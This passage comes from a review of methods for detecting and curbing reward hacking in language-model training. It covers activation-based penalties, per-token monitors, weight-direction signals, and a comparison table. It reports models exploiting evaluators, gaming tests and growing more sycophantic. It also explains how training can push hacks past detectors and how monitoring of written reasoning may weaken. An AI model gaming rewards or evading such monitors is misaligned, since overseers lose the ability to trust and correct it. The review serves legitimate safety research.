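where $\sigma$ is again the logistic function. The hack rate of Phi-4-mini fell from 84.0 per cent with $\alpha = 1$ to 24.9 per cent with $\alpha = 2$, and higher values of $\alpha$ added little. The formula explains the threshold. A successful hack earns 3.5 points. At $z = 1$ the multiplier is 0.27 when $\alpha = 1$, so the hack still earns 0.94 points, more than the 0.5 points for an honest program that compiles but fails. When $\alpha = 2$ the multiplier is −0.46 and the hack loses 1.6 points.

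With $\alpha = 2$, a correct program that scores above its group's average also loses its whole reward or more. This did little harm in an environment without the loophole, where the penalised model solved 15.0 per cent of test problems and a normally trained model solved 15.2 per cent.

The paper's description of the penalty can't be quite right. In that description, the score comes from the last token of the prompt, which every answer in a group shares, so all the scores would be equal and the penalty would never apply. The researchers presumably used activations from the answers, as they did when they measured the AUROC.

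Another language model, Claude 4.5 Haiku, read each answer and judged whether it exploited the evaluator. A penalty based on its judgments cut the hack rate almost as much, to 31.6 per cent. Access to the activations therefore gave only a modest advantage for a hack that is visible in the text.

### Monitors that score each token

Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026), in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, built a monitor that can stop a hack while the model is writing it, which a judge that reads only finished answers can't do. They fine-tuned two versions each of a Qwen, a Llama and a Falcon model with 7 or 8 billion parameters, one on ordinary instructions and the other on School of Reward Hacks, a dataset of answers that exploit the way they will be scored.

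The monitor passes the activations of the last four layers through sparse autoencoders. A simple classifier for each layer then uses the resulting features to estimate, at every token, the probability that the activations came from the hacking version. The monitor averages these probabilities over the tokens and layers and flags the answer if the average is at least 0.5.

The researchers tested the monitor on versions it had not seen, fine-tuned on mixtures with 5, 10, 50 or 90 per cent hacking examples, and treated GPT-4o's verdicts on the answers as ground truth. Across the mixtures and the pure hacking versions, the F1 score ranged from 0.76 to 0.96. A monitor that flags everything has an F1 of $2p/(1+p)$, where $p$ is the share of answers that hack, so it reaches 0.90 if 82 per cent do. High scores on the versions trained mostly on hacks are therefore weak evidence. The scores of 0.76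 to 0.91 on the 5 per cent mixtures are stronger evidence if those models hacked less often.

The classifier learns to identify which fine-tuning data shaped the activations, so it may respond to any difference between the two sets, such as tone. Its agreement with GPT-4o suggests that it does detect hacking, at least the kinds in School of Reward Hacks. The mixtures combine the same two kinds of data as the training data, so they don't test whether it detects a new exploit.

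In Llama the signal was strongest early in the written reasoning and then faded, while in Qwen it rose towards the end. A developer who stopped monitoring after the first few hundred tokens might therefore detect gaming in Llama but miss it in Qwen. Wilhelm and colleagues also found that in some lightly contaminated models the signal was stronger when the model reasoned before answering. The monitor reads the reasoning in that case and the answer otherwise, so some of the difference may come from the kind of text it reads.

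### A turn in the direction of training

All of these signals judge answers. Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, look at the weights instead. At step $t$, they subtract the original weights from the current ones:

$$\Delta W_t = W_t - W_0$$

A singular value decomposition splits this change in each weight matrix into a sum of simple patterns, ordered by size. Each pattern responds to one feature of the layer's input by moving the layer's output in one direction. The researchers use cosine similarity to compare the largest pattern's output direction at two points in training.

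In one experiment, Qwen2.5-3B was trained on mathematics problems whose prompts contain an exploitable hint. The cosine between steps 20 and 80 was about 0.8 in a clean run. In a run where the model hacked the reward, it was about 0.6, and it fell below 0.1 in some layers. Keeping the five largest patterns instead of one gave the same result.

The signal is attractive because it requires no labels for individual answers, but it was measured too late to serve as a warning. Without countermeasures, the proxy reward was close to 0.9 within about 50 steps, so the hack had already taken over before the comparison with step 80. A more useful test would check whether the direction starts to turn before the reward does. The direction might also turn when a model learns a second legitimate skill, for example after a change in the order of its training problems. The experiment covered only one small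 model and one loophole, so it cannot settle these questions, and the researchers present the work as preliminary.

They also used the finding to develop a remedy. They trained the model briefly on clean examples, recorded the main directions of change, and then kept only the part of each reinforcement learning update that lay along those directions. After two passes through the data, ordinary training runs had a true reward of zero, while the restricted runs scored between 0.51 and 0.53. The strictest version, with a single direction, had not begun to exploit the hint heavily by step 400. Versions with five or ten directions began to do so at about step 200.

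### What each signal needs and what it flags

| Signal | What the developer needs | What it flags | Test on an unfamiliar exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster Separation Index | A reward model with a bottleneck, and answers from the starting model | A batch of answers | None beyond symptoms GPT-4 was told to look for |
| Auditor | The reward model's activations, human comparisons and a trained Hacker | One answer | AUROC of 75–77% between sycophancy and padding, 55–62% to or from test gaming |
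| Energy loss | The policy's activations, and the starting model's energy loss on the same prompts | One answer | None on planted loopholes |
| Shortcut direction | The policy's activations and 60 pairs of sentences | One answer | AUROC of 97% on test rewriting |
| Token monitor | The policy's activations, a clean model and a hacking one | Each token, then one answer | New mixtures of familiar hacks only |
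| Update direction | The weights at two steps, and a clean run for comparison | A whole run | One loophole, with no transfer test |

A developer can apply reward-model signals to any policy, including one whose activations are unavailable. But these signals can only reflect what the reward model represents. When the reward comes from running tests, there may be no reward model to inspect, and the most abrupt hacking occurs in this setting. Policy signals work with any kind of reward, but they can change as the policy changes.

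The Auditor's transfer results show most clearly how much a detector depends on its examples. An Auditor trained on sycophancy detected padding almost as well as it detected sycophancy, but transfer to or from test gaming was little better than guessing. But the Hacker's skills carried over well. A Hacker trained only to game tests also became more sycophantic, with the rate rising from 36.2 to 58.7 per cent of cases. New forms of gaming can therefore spread to areas where the detector has never seen an example.

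While hacks are rare, most alarms about single answers are false, but the number of alarms per step can still be informative. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 5.6 per cent of honest answers and misses 5.2 per cent of hacks, similar to the Auditor's better figures. With 256 answers per step and no hacking, it raises about 14 alarms per step, normally varying by about 4. When the hack rate reaches 5 per cent, the number of alarms rises to about 26, which a developer would notice in a single step. If hacking then spreads as fast as in the secret-word runs, the developer has about 13 steps before half of the answers are hacks. This calculation assumes that the false-alarm rate stays constant as the policy changes, which none of these studies shows.

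### How far the signals can be trusted

Nearly all of this evidence correlates signals with hacks that the researchers had planted or could describe beforehand. A signal can track a hack closely without helping to cause it. Wu and Tang tested this by removing the shortcut component from Phi-4-mini's activations while the model wrote its answers in training. The model still learned to hack 72.3 per cent of test problems, so it could find the exploit without the activity the detector measures. Removing the PRIME directions from a coding model had a larger relative effect, but the researchers had computed those directions after hacking began.

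If hacking doesn't require the signal, training against the signal can remove it without stopping the hacking. The shortcut penalty creates this pressure because it compares answers within a group. When all 16 answers in a group hack, those with above-average shortcut scores lose their reward, while those below the average keep the full 3.5 points. GRPO then favours hacks that look less like shortcuts. Wu and Tang penalised only above-average scores so that the model would gain nothing by suppressing its score, but low scorers still gain relative to the rest of the group. Even with the penalty, Phi-4-mini hacked about a quarter of the test problems.

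The Auditor has faced the most direct attack, because the Hacker is trained to fool it. It holds up because the researchers update it whenever the Hacker's answers start to pass as genuine, and they store the answers that fooled it for later training. They freeze it before training the final policy because they expect that policy to put less pressure on it than the Hacker did. The final policy still gamed the programming tests about five times as often as the model it started from.

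Written reasoning has the same weakness once training acts on it, as Google's training run showed. It may also become less useful as evidence even without such pressure, which has added to the interest in activations. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey therefore considers it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect activations directly. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that the limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood and that some of the most useful techniques could degrade as AI develops.
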